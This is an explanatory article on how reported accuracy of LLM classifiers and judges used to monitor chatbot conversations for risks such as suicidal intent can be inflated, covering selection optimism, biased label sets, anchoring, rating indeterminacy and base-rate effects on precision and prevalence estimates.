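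The result is weak evidence of a monitor's accuracy in use. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, and the judges graded a chatbot's replies against specific criteria. A monitor for suicidal intent has to find signs of it in what real users write. The cross-validated kappa is a fair estimate for new DistressBench tasks, but Rein and colleagues don't claim it holds for live crisis chats.

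### Judges chosen on 30 or 40 examples

Other studies chose their judges on far fewer examples. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested whether AI assistants leave out important warnings when their memory contains a note such as "prefers short, simple answers". Two LLM judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen3.8 Flash, checked whether each answer contained the critical items for that question. Cahyono chose them after comparing candidates on 40 archived answers with 80 critical items. Each agreed with a third model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 91% of those items. In the main run, the two judges agreed with each other on 82% of 39,195 items.

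The 91% is each judge's agreement with Terra, while the 82% is the judges' agreement with each other, so the 9-point gap need not come from selection. If each judge differs from Terra on 9% of yes-or-no verdicts, and these differences are independent, the judges should agree with each other on 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%. The 82% is close to that, so the figures are compatible with almost no inflation. If the judges tended to differ from Terra on the same items, their expected agreement would be higher and the drop would be real. The main run also used different questions from the archived answers, so even a real drop would combine inflation from selection with the effect of changing the data.

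The small check was noisy, with agreement varying between 88% and 95% when Cahyono repeated it. If the true agreement is 91%, the standard error on 80 items is about 3 points, and choosing the best of five equally good, independent judges would inflate the chosen judge's score by almost 4 points.

A more basic problem is that the reference was another language model. Cahyono acknowledges that the paper reports no agreement between judges and humans, so neither figure shows how often the judges were right. The 91% also covers only one of the labels the study needed. The main results depend on whether an answer contains a signal to the user that something was left out, and on that label the two judges agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.25. Cahyono therefore counted an omission as silent only if neither judge found such a signal.

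*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 18 chatbots on 22 safety criteria in 32,555 simulated conversations with teenagers. To choose a judge, Mock and colleagues compared LLMs with ten clinicians on 30 conversations, with three clinicians reviewing each one. For each criterion, the clinicians decided whether it applied and, if so, whether the chatbot had met it, partly met it or missed it. At least two clinicians agreed on 612 of the 658 pairs of conversation and criterion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched this majority on 91% of those pairs and GPT-6.1 Sol on 89%, so Mock and colleagues chose Sonnet.

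With two candidates and 612 pairs, the formula gives an optimism of at most 0.7 points. But the pairs come from only 30 conversations, about 20 per conversation, and verdicts on the same conversation aren't independent. If the judge's mistakes within a conversation had a correlation of 0.1, the 612 pairs would carry as much information as about 200 independent ones, and the optimism would still be small, at about 1 point.

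The 91% is also misleading because the criterion did not apply in most pairs, so the figure mainly reflects agreement that there was nothing to grade. Sonnet and the clinician majority both graded the chatbot's reply in only 58 pairs, a tenth of those labelled. Their agreement on these pairs matters most for the study's failure rates, and it was 0.66 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient related to kappa.

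Besides choosing between two judges, Mock and colleagues compared four prompt formats on eight conversations that clinicians had reviewed, and updated the criteria after the two rounds of review that produced the 30 labelled conversations. They validated the judge on these 30 conversations and note that some of the failures it recorded may be its own errors. Without a second set of clinician labels, nobody can tell how much the earlier choices raised the 91%.

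### 4,480 configurations and a separate test set

A much larger search used a safer design. In *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025) looked for cheap LLM judges that accurately predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. They combined 80 prompts, seven models, four temperature settings (which control how random a model's output is) and the choice of whether to show the answers in both orders, for a total of 4,480 configurations.

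They scored all of them on 400 instructions, kept the 1,200 that best combined agreement with low cost, and scored those on 1,200 instructions. The best 400 went on to a final round with 3,548 instructions. They picked the best small, medium and large judge from this round and tested the three on 3,000 instructions not used in the selection. The judges' agreement with human preferences was 45%, 47% and 49%, where random answers would score 33%.

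These test scores are free of selection optimism and don't show how large it was during the search, but the formula gives an upper limit. For 4,480 equally good, independent configurations with an agreement of about 45%, the best score would be about 9 points too high on 400 instructions and 3 points too high on 3,548. The real figures were probably much lower, because many configurations differed only in small details of the prompt and the larger models were clearly better than the smaller ones. Still, quoting the best score from the first round could have overstated agreement by several points.

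Salinas and colleagues also ran the same three judges on the test set of PandaLM, an earlier judge model. Agreement there was 67%, 78% and 76%, which is 22 to 31 points higher than on their own test instructions, although random answers would score 33% on both sets. Agreement for a simple rule that always prefers the longer answer also rose, from 42% to 60%. Here the choice of labelled set changed agreement several times more than selection could have, even under the worst assumptions.

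### What image classifiers and Kaggle competitions showed

Machine learning researchers asked a similar question about their benchmarks before LLM judges existed. For almost a decade, they had tested new image classifiers on the same public test sets and published whichever scored best. This looked like selection on a huge scale, so many feared the reported progress was partly luck.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures for collecting and labelling images as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by 11 to 14 points on the new ImageNet test set.

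The drop may reflect both selection and differences between the old and new images, but comparing classifiers helps to separate the two. Classifiers that did better on the old images tended to lead by even more on the new ones. If their high scores had come from overfitting to the old test set, they should have lost much of that lead. Recht and colleagues concluded that reusing the test set had not caused the drop, and that the new images were probably slightly harder.

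Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test of whether reusing test data inflates scores. Competitors can submit predictions many times and see their score on one part of the test data. The final ranking uses a separate part that counts only once. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) compared the two scores in more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

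These results are good evidence that repeated use of a test set need not ruin it. But much of the reassurance comes from size. ImageNet classifiers are usually scored on 50,000 images, while LLM classifiers are often chosen on 30 to 200 conversations. The formula gives the following inflation, in percentage points, for equally good candidates with a true agreement of 85% and a correlation of 0.7 between their scores:

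| Candidates | 30 examples | 100 examples | 200 examples | 3,000 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | less than 0.1 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 0.2 |

With 50,000 examples, even a hundred candidates produce almost no inflation. With 30 examples, twenty candidates are enough to make 85% accuracy look like about 92%. The finding that reuse did little harm to large test sets therefore can't simply be applied to small ones.

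The drop in accuracy on new data may carry over better to LLM classifiers. On ImageNet, accuracy fell by more than 10 points on new images collected in nearly the same way as the old ones, and reuse of the old test set caused little of that drop. Live conversations usually differ from a labelled set far more than the new images differed from the old ones, so a similar drop is plausible on live conversations.

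### How the choice of configuration changes research conclusions

The choice of configuration can also change the statistics a classifier produces, even when agreement hardly changes. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 chatbots in their benchmark with the 308th-ranked panel, which shared no judges with the winning panel and had a kappa only 0.014 lower. It put the chatbots in almost the same order but scored them 4.5 points lower on average. A reader can therefore use either panel to compare chatbots, but the estimate of how often chatbots meet the criteria depends on the panel.

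In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 37 labelling tasks from published social science research and had 18 models label the texts using several prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos in the United Kingdom contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they ran the same regression with human labels and with LLM labels. They counted the LLM-based conclusion as wrong if the LLM labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed one that the human labels showed, or showed one in the opposite direction.

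The most capable models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. These figures are averages over all reasonable configurations, so they describe a researcher who picks one without looking at any results, and they do not measure selection optimism. Some of the errors are also less serious than they sound. When the human labels gave a p-value close to 0.05, the usual threshold for significance, error rates approached 70%, because a few changed labels can move such a result across the threshold.

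Selection becomes possible when a researcher sees the results before choosing a configuration. For each hypothesis, there were about 90 to 126 configurations to choose from. Where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one configuration produced one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where they showed a difference, at least one configuration missed it in 98.1% of cases and at least one reversed it in 68.3%. These figures include models with as few as 1 billion parameters, and a researcher who considered only strong models would presumably have fewer wrong results to choose from.

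Baumann and colleagues also found that prompt wording accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in error risk, compared with 21% for the task and 8% for the model's labelling performance. This means that no style of prompt was reliably safer than another. Different prompts still produced different labels, so a researcher who compares the final results can choose a prompt that gives the desired one.

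The same could happen with a monitor. Suppose a company has five configurations that each agree with clinicians on about 90% of conversations, but their estimates of the share of users who show emotional dependence range from 0.5% to 2%. If the company sees these estimates before it chooses a configuration, it can publish the lowest one alongside its agreement figure. Checking agreement on a held-out set would not expose this choice, because the agreement figure is correct. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers register their configuration in advance and report every combination they tested.

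The study also tested ways to reduce errors with human labels. Using 100 human labels and no LLM labels kept false positives to around 10%, compared with 30 to 40% when human and LLM labels were pooled without correction. This is partly because a small sample rarely produces a significant result of any kind, so it also misses many real differences. Even with 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was still about 20%. Statistical corrections for LLM errors also reduced false positives, but they increased the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

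### When selection optimism is large and when it is negligible

Selection optimism is probably negligible when a developer compares two or three finished configurations on several hundred independent examples, or when the selection set contains thousands of examples. It is also small when the candidates are nearly identical or, as in DistressBench, are different combinations of the same few models. In these cases, a large gap between the published figure and performance in use almost certainly has another cause.

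The inflation can reach 5 points or more when a developer compares dozens of quite different configurations of similar quality on fewer than about 100 examples. It can be just as large on a bigger set if the developer chooses by sensitivity, because sensitivity is calculated from the true cases alone. In the table above, choosing the best of 20 candidates on 200 conversations inflates raw agreement by 2.6 points. If 20 of those conversations are true cases and the true sensitivity is 80%, choosing by sensitivity inflates it by about 9 points.

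Many developers read a classifier's mistakes, rewrite the prompt and test it again on the same conversations. The evidence on inflation is weakest for this way of working. Rein et al. and Salinas et al. both chose from a fixed list of candidates. Kaggle competitors adapted to their scores, but usually without seeing the correct labels for the test data. Developers who read individual errors see those labels, so the inflation could be larger than any of these studies found.

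## How can the labelled examples themselves make agreement look too high?

Selection optimism arises when a developer compares classifiers. But even a single classifier, tested once, can score too high if the people who built the labelled set left out the hard conversations or let a model's labels influence the reference labels. A held-out set doesn't prevent this, because developers usually build it the same way as the selection set.

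### Leaving out the hard conversations

People tend to disagree about ambiguous conversations, and classifiers probably make more mistakes on them. Suppose 80 of 100 conversations are clear and 20 are ambiguous, and a classifier matches the reference label on 95% of the clear ones and 60% of the ambiguous ones. Its agreement on the whole set is 88%. If the developer drops the ambiguous conversations, agreement rises to 95%, but live traffic still contains ambiguous conversations.

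Sometimes readers can tell only from the denominator that disputed examples were left out. Mock and colleagues reported 91% agreement after excluding 46 pairs of conversation and criterion on which no two clinicians gave the same verdict. Counting all 46 as mistakes would lower the figure to about 85%, a useful lower bound.

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) tests whether speech models indicate that a recording does not answer a question. For one set of questions, two annotators checked the same 20 items and agreed on 16. The team dropped the other four under a fixed rule instead of settling the disputes. The rule prevents researchers from choosing which disputes to drop, but it still removes difficult items. Only one annotator checked each item outside those 20, so similar disputes probably went unnoticed.

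The team handled a second set of questions more carefully. An automatic check flagged 12 questions whose answers seemed missing from a speech-recognition transcript, and someone listened to the recordings. The team dropped four questions, three of them because the answer was not audible in the 30 seconds that the models received. They kept the other eight because the answer was clearly audible and the transcript had only garbled a name, for example "Ontario" for "Monterey". One of the tested systems relied on speech recognition, so dropping those eight would have removed questions it was likely to get wrong.

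A monitor's developer can likewise reasonably exclude conversations that the monitor would never process, such as those in an unsupported language. But excluding conversations because people or classifiers find them difficult makes the test easier than the monitor's actual task.

### Balancing the sample by label

Developers often sample equal numbers of positive and negative conversations so that reviewers see enough examples of a rare label, but the resulting figures apply to an artificial mix. Balancing by the true label raises kappa, as the worked example at the start showed, while balancing by the classifier's own label has different effects.

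Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built Thinkingbox, a test environment in which AI agents carry out business tasks for a simulated user. A language model plays the user and is supposed to stick to the facts it has been given. Two LLM judges checked 19,390 of its messages for unsupported or contradictory claims, debated the cases on which they differed, and flagged 6.3% of the messages. Two people then labelled 60 flagged and 60 unflagged messages without seeing the judges' labels:

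| | 60 flagged messages | 60 unflagged messages |
|---|---|---|
| The two reviewers agreed with each other | 54 | 60 |
| Reviewer A confirmed the judges' label | 32 | 60 |
| Reviewer B confirmed the judges' label | 30 | 60 |

The reviewers agreed with each other on 54 of the 60 flagged messages, but they often agreed that the flag was wrong. After settling their six disagreements, they upheld 34 of the flags.

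The judges' final labels therefore matched the reviewers' on 94 of 120 messages, or 78%. Li and colleagues state that this figure does not describe accuracy across all messages. In this case, balancing made raw agreement look too low. Since 93% of all messages were unflagged, weighting the two groups by their real shares gives agreement of about 97%.

This design can make sensitivity look too high. The judges' sensitivity appears to be 100% because every message that the reviewers considered unsupported was among the flagged ones. But the 60 unflagged messages they reviewed represent 18,106. With no mistakes found among those 60, the error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. That would mean almost 1,100 missed messages, compared with about 700 correctly flagged ones, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 40%.

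Li and colleagues also left out the messages on which the judges never agreed. There were only 57 of these, or 0.3% of the total, so leaving them out could hardly have changed the result.

### Asking reviewers to check a model's labels

Checking a label is quicker than assigning one, but reviewers who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

In *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, a study of how people ask chatbots for legal help, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol to label 2,122 conversations by whether the user was seeking legal guidance. Two reviewers then separately checked Sol's labels on 200 of the conversations, about half of which an initial model pass had labelled positive, and changed any they thought were wrong. The reviewers agreed with each other on 96.5% of the guidance labels (kappa 0.927). Checking existing labels allowed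 both reviewers to cover all 200 conversations, but Mohseni and Spanakis acknowledge that it risked anchoring them to Sol's answers.

When both reviewers see the model's label before choosing their own, anchoring can raise their agreement with each other. It can also raise the model's measured agreement, because the reference labels shift towards the model's. If reviewers working independently would contradict the model on 15% of conversations, but accept half of those labels when they see them first, the model's agreement rises from 85% to 92.5%.

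The problem can also carry over to other classifiers. Mohseni and Spanakis trained smaller models on Sol's labels for the remaining conversations and tested them on the 200 that the reviewers had checked. The best model that read the full conversation reached 84.5% accuracy. If the reviewers had left some of Sol's mistakes in place, a model that had learned to repeat those mistakes would have been marked correct.

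Nobody can tell how large this effect was, because the reviewers labelled none of the 200 conversations from scratch. They did correct some labels, since the number of positives fell from 88 to 84. Developers who use this method can estimate the anchoring by hiding the model's labels from reviewers for a random subset of, say, 50 conversations. If reviewers disagree with the model much more often on that subset than on the rest, the labels they made after seeing the model's make its agreement look too high.

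### Repairing reference labels after a disagreement

Human labels contain mistakes, and a developer who looks at a classifier's apparent errors will find some of them. Nesterenko and colleagues compared seven candidate models as judges of 93 hand-graded answers. They inspected the disagreements and found two mistakes. One reference answer listed only one of two properties mentioned in the recording, so answers that gave both counted as wrong. In the other case, a grader had rejected an answer that matched the reference word for word, although a nearly identical answer had been accepted. After these corrections, the chosen judge's agreement rose from 87 to 88 of 93.

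These corrections were justified because anyone could confirm them from the recording or the reference answer, without relying on the judge's opinion. Nesterenko and colleagues also disclosed them properly, giving the reason for each and the agreement before and after. The best candidate beat the chosen judge by a single answer, so correcting even one item can affect a close comparison. A developer should rescore every candidate after any correction.

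Repairs become a problem when the reviewer has to make a judgement call. Suppose a classifier is right on 180 of 200 conversations, and a human coder independently makes 10 mistakes. On a yes-or-no label, they will typically disagree on 28 conversations, 9 because of the coder's mistakes and 19 because of the classifier's:

| | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Before any repair | 86% |
| After correcting the coder's 9 mistakes | 90.5% |
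| After also giving way on 5 of the classifier's 19 mistakes | 93% |
| Classifier's true accuracy | 90% |

Correcting real mistakes brings agreement close to the truth. But if the reviewer knows which label came from the classifier and is persuaded by it in a few doubtful cases, the figure becomes too high. Nothing offsets this, because a reviewer who reads only the disagreements never finds the conversations that the coder and the classifier both got wrong.

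A second person should therefore review the conversations on which the classifier and coder disagreed, without knowing which label is the classifier's. They should also review a random sample of those on which the two agreed. The published report should give the number of labels reviewed and changed, the reasons for the changes, and the agreement before and after.

### Relying on one coder

If only one person labels the examples, nobody can check whether another person would have assigned the same labels. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used an LLM classifier to label how users respond to a chatbot's answers in 489,283 exchanges. A user might accept the answer, check it by asking for a source, or challenge it. One person, who could not see the classifier's labels, audited 650 exchanges. Precision was 0.81 for accepting, 0.89 for checking and 0.92 for challenging.

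Biswas and Lin state that these figures measure agreement with one person's reading of the categories. A single coder's careless mistakes lower agreement. But if the coder also wrote the classifier's prompt, as often happens in small teams, the coder and the classifier may apply the same unusual interpretation. The classifier then appears accurate on a distinction that other people would draw differently.

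The audit also sampled exchanges by the classifier's label, so it provides no estimate of sensitivity. The precision of 0.81 for accepting implies that roughly 50,000 of the approximately 263,000 exchanges given that label belonged in other categories. If all of these were checks or challenges, the classifier would have found only about two thirds of the checks and challenges in the data. The true share may well be higher, since some of the 50,000 probably belonged in a fourth category for replies that do not engage with a claim.

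Biswas and Lin describe the validation still needed, in which at least two people would independently label a sample of exchanges without seeing the classifier's labels. For each category, the sample would include exchanges the classifier did not assign to that category. The researchers would then report how often the labellers agreed with each other and, after settling the disagreements, a full confusion matrix.

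### When more than one label is defensible

A second coder will disagree with the first on some examples, but not every disagreement is a mistake. A user who writes "I can't do this anymore" during an argument about work may or may not be expressing suicidal intent, and a careful clinician might consider both labels reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It can arise when the text lacks context or the label's definition is incomplete.

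Most labelling tasks are forced-choice, so a rater has to pick one label even when two seem reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues compare this with asking for a response set, meaning every label that the rater could defend. The following example shows what forced choice hides, assuming that raters who find both labels reasonable pick "yes" half the time:

| | Only "yes" is defensible | Only "no" is defensible | Both are defensible | Raters who pick "yes" when forced |
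|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 30% | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| Conversation B | 0% | 40% | 60% | 30% |

Conversations A and B have identical forced-choice results, but 30% of raters consider "yes" defensible for A and 60% for B. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice answers reveal the response sets only if the task has an option for every combination of labels. For a yes-or-no task, that means adding "maybe" and telling raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

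This matters for choosing a judge because people and models may choose differently when both labels seem reasonable. Suppose that in such cases clinicians pick "no" and a judge picks "yes". They will disagree on every such conversation, even though they interpret it the same way. A judge that interprets the conversations less well but also leans towards "no" could score higher.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. On a task about toxic comments, Mistral Small ranked second worst under standard forced-choice validation but best when they compared response sets. Claude Sonnet 3.5 ranked first under forced choice, but its decisions about whether outputs were toxic were 30% less consistent with human decisions than Mistral Small's. This gap was the largest they report and is not typical. The result also depends on treating response sets as the right standard,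 which is reasonable when the labels are open to interpretation.

With response sets, whoever uses the classifier can decide how to treat doubtful cases. A company that offers users a crisis line might flag every conversation that someone could reasonably read as suicidal. A researcher estimating how common suicidal intent is might publish one figure with the doubtful cases and one without.

Accepting either label as correct would also inflate agreement. In the earlier example with 20 ambiguous conversations, it would raise agreement from 88% to 96%, more than dropping those conversations would. Guerdan and colleagues avoid this by asking the judge for response sets too and comparing them with the human ones.

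### Testing whether a model can replace a human annotator

If people disagree, a developer may ask whether the model fits in with a group of annotators as well as one of its members does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn this question into a statistical test. It needs at least three annotators and between 50 and 100 randomly sampled examples. For categorical labels, it works as follows:

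1. Leave out one annotator. For each example, calculate what share of the remaining annotators match the model's label and what share match the left-out annotator's label.
2. Count how often the model does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's rate is significantly higher than the annotator's rate minus a margin, ε. The margin reflects the lower cost of using a model.
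4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose the model does at least as well as a clinician on 88 of 100 conversations, and the clinician does at least as well as the model on 90. An ε of 0.15 lowers the rate the model has to beat from 90% to 75%. The model's 88% is 13 points above that, or about 2.8 standard errors, so it wins the comparison despite doing slightly worse than the clinician.

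Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models. Closed models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 passed on eight of the datasets. A pass is good evidence that the model represents the group's views about as well as a typical member does, allowing for the margin. That result is more informative than an agreement figure with no human comparison, and the test keeps individual annotators' views instead of reducing them to a majority vote.

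But passing the test does not show that the labels are correct. Calderon and colleagues assume that no gold labels are available, so the annotators are the standard. If they are poorly trained, the model only has to match them. The result also depends on ε, which the developer should fix before seeing any scores. It applies only to examples like those in the sample.

The basic version is especially unsuitable for rare labels. If 1 of 100 conversations is a true case and all the clinicians recognize it, a classifier that never flags anything ties with each clinician on the other 99, so it trails them by only one percentage point and passes easily. A developer of a suicide monitor would need to use the modification that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

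### Why agreement above the human level is not proof of accuracy

Developers sometimes report that a classifier agrees with human labels more often than people agree with each other. This can happen simply because the two figures use different references. Suppose three coders and a classifier are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no label and make their mistakes independently. Any two coders will agree on about 75% of conversations. The coders' majority label is right 94% of the time, so the classifier will agree with it on about 81%. The classifier's agreement is 6 points higher than the coders', although it is only as accurate as each of them. A fair comparison would score each coder against the others' labels in the same way as the classifier, as the alternative annotator test does.

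Even with a fair comparison, the classifier and the coders may make the same mistakes. Suppose that 10 of 100 conversations express suicidal intent indirectly and that two coders miss all 10. On the other 90, each coder independently mislabels 10%. The coders agree with each other on about 84 conversations. A classifier that also misses the 10 indirect cases but labels everything else correctly will agree with each coder on 91. Its agreement is higher because it makes fewer mistakes on the other 90 conversations, but the agreement figures do not show that it misses every indirect case.

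*All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) found a similar problem in ratings of classroom teaching, on which even expert raters were very unreliable. One family of models achieved "super-human" results by standard metrics. But methods that accounted for the unreliable labels showed that models were relying on spurious correlations, and that both models and human raters had racial biases.

When agreement between human coders is low, as with the clinicians' kappa on DistressBench's disclaimers, it is also easier for a classifier to beat. If reviewers agree closely after seeing the same model's labels, their agreement is no longer an independent benchmark. To find mistakes that the coders and the classifier share, a developer needs information the coders did not have, such as a specialist's assessment based on the user's later messages.

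## What happens when the thing being detected is rare?

Even a carefully labelled set usually contains a much larger share of true cases than live traffic does. Because of the lower base rate in live traffic, most of the classifier's alarms can be false, and the share of conversations it flags can be far from the share that are true cases, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same as on the labelled set.

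### Why most alarms can be false

Let π be the base rate. The classifier correctly flags a share of all conversations equal to sensitivity × π, and wrongly flags a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − π). Precision is the correct flags divided by all flags:

precision = sensitivity × π / [sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)]

As a behaviour becomes rarer, the correct flags disappear with it. The false ones remain, because there are always plenty of non-cases to mislabel.

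*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an LLM classifier built to find conversations about mental health and run on 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat, a public collection. To validate the classifier, two reviewers coded 370 randomly selected conversations, and a third settled the 22 they disagreed on. Against these labels, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87%, a specificity of 95% and a precision of 67%. By the formula, those figures imply that about 10% of the 370 conversations were true cases.

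Many behaviours that monitors look for are far rarer than that. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. To get a sense of scale, suppose that the same percentage of conversations were true cases, and that a classifier with McBain and colleagues' error rates read a million conversations. It would find 1,305 of the 1,500 true cases and raise about 49,900 false alarms, so only 1 alarm in 39 would be correct.

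The table gives precision for a classifier with 87% sensitivity:

| Base rate | Specificity 95% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 66% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% | 90% |
| 0.15% | 2.5% | 12% | 57% |

A developer who tests a monitor on equal numbers of cases and non-cases could truthfully report 95% precision even if 97.5% of its alarms are false in use.

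Raising sensitivity barely improves precision when cases are rare. At a base rate of 1% and a specificity of 95%, finding every true case would raise precision only from 15% to 17%. At a base rate of 0.15%, a classifier needs a specificity of about 99.87% for half its alarms to be correct. To show that specificity with 95% confidence, a developer would need to test the classifier on about 2,300 labelled non-cases without a single false alarm. McBain and colleagues' sample contained about 330 non-cases, so even a result with no false alarms could not have shown that a classifier was specific enough.

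One remedy is to run a second check on the flagged conversations, where true cases are more common (2.5% in the example). A second classifier with the same error rates, making mistakes independently of the first, would raise precision to about 31%. But it would also miss some of the cases the first one found, lowering sensitivity to 76%. Two language models often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller.

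### Low precision when cases are common

A weak classifier can raise mostly false alarms even when cases are not rare. Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026), in *TherapyGym*, tested an LLM judge on simulated therapy sessions between a chatbot and a patient played by another model. One of its labels marks sessions in which the chatbot failed to address a risk of self-harm or harm to others. The label therefore describes the chatbot's behaviour, not whether the patient was at risk. Clinicians had labelled the same sessions:

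| | Clinicians found a failure | Clinicians found none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 21 | 31 |
| Judge does not flag | 5 | 40 |

The judge's recall was 0.81 and its precision 0.40. More than a quarter of the sessions contained a failure, yet most of its flags were wrong because specificity was only 56%. At a base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 2%.

The base rate of such failures also changes when developers improve the chatbot. Huang and colleagues trained a chatbot with the judge's scores as part of the reward. In samples of 20 sessions each, clinicians found a failure to address a crisis in 50% of sessions before training and 20% afterwards. At the error rates in the table, that change alone would cut the judge's precision from 65% to 32%.

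Another label is for giving medical advice. None of the chatbots in the test set gave any, so Huang and colleagues could not calculate recall. They instead inserted a sentence of medical advice into each of 30 sessions, and the judge flagged all 30. This is good evidence that it recognizes explicit advice, though template sentences may be easier to spot than advice that a chatbot works into its own reply. The judge also raised no false alarms on the 97 sessions without such advice, but with only 97 sessions, the false-alarm rate could still be 3%. At that rate, if 1% of sessions contained medical advice, three quarters of the alarms would be false even if the judge never missed a case.

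How much low precision matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Huang and colleagues favoured recall because missing a violation is worse than flagging a harmless session. OpenAI likewise accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Displaying a crisis line unnecessarily 38 times for every useful display may be acceptable, but the same ratio would be much harder to justify if each alarm led to a call to the user's family.

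### Why the flagged share is not the base rate

Companies and researchers also use classifiers to estimate how common a behaviour is. The obvious estimate is the share of conversations that the classifier flags, but that share includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If f is the flagged share, then

f = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Solving for π gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

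π = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts the false alarms that would occur if there were no true cases. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the rate at which the classifier flags cases minus the rate at which it flags non-cases. It is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that flags both equally often.

A classifier with 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags too many conversations whenever the true share is below about 28%, because false alarms then outnumber missed cases. Above that, it flags too few. Such a classifier therefore usually overstates how common rare behaviours are, and the error can be severe. At a true share of 0.15%, it would flag 5.1% of conversations, which is 34 times the true share.

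The correction can also show that the published figures are inconsistent. One of McBain and colleagues' two estimates used a broad definition, counting any conversation with at least limited mental health content, and the classifier flagged 4.90% of conversations. But a classifier with 95% specificity should flag about 5% even if nobody mentioned mental health. The corrected share is (0.049 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.82, or about −0.1%.

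The true share is not zero, since the reviewers found mental health content in about 10% of their sample. The validation figures imply that the classifier flagged about 50 of the 370 conversations, or 13 to 14%, nearly three times the share it flagged in the full dataset. So large a difference is very unlikely to arise by chance in a random sample. Most likely, either the validation used a different rule for turning the classifier's scores into a yes or no, or the sample came from a different pool of conversations. In either case, the 95% specificity does not seem to apply to the classification that produced the 4.90%.

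Under a narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, the classifier flagged 0.21% of conversations. The reviewers had labelled only whether a conversation was related to mental health, so their labels can't be used to calculate error rates for this definition. The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on those error rates. McBain and colleagues set out to show how much the definition alone can change the estimate, and the two flagged shares differ by a factor of 23.

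A developer who knows precision and recall can also use a simpler correction, which is to multiply the flagged share by precision to get the share of true positives, then divide by recall to add the missed cases. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and used a language model to label each one as asking for information, doing a task or "Expressing" (sharing emotions, statements or reflections). On 194 hand-labelled conversations, the Expressing label had a recall of 0.78 but a precision of 0.35.

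By the end of the study, the model labelled roughly a fifth of conversations as Expressing. If precision (0.35) and recall (0.78) were the same then as in the sample, the true share would be 20% × 0.35 / 0.78, or about 9%. This simpler correction is unreliable when the labelled set has a different base rate from the traffic, because precision then changes even if the classifier's error rates do not. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the flagged share as a noisy upper bound.

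### Users, conversations and messages

A base rate also depends on what is being counted. OpenAI published its estimates in October 2025 for both users and messages:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures in the first row use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

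Even with identical definitions, calculating either figure from the other would require knowing how the messages are spread across users. The same is true of conversations. Suppose 10,000 users have 20 conversations each in a week, and 15 of the users, or 0.15%, express suicidal intent. If each does so in only one conversation, 0.0075% of conversations are true cases. If each does so in all 20, the share is 0.15%, which is 20 times as high. Using OpenAI's 0.15% as the base rate for a monitor that reads single conversations would therefore be a mistake.

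False alarms also accumulate over a user's conversations. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations, and its mistakes are independent, then each week it will wrongly flag about 2% of users who have 20 harmless conversations. That is 13 times the share of users in OpenAI's estimate. A specificity that looks excellent per conversation can therefore be far too low for counting users.

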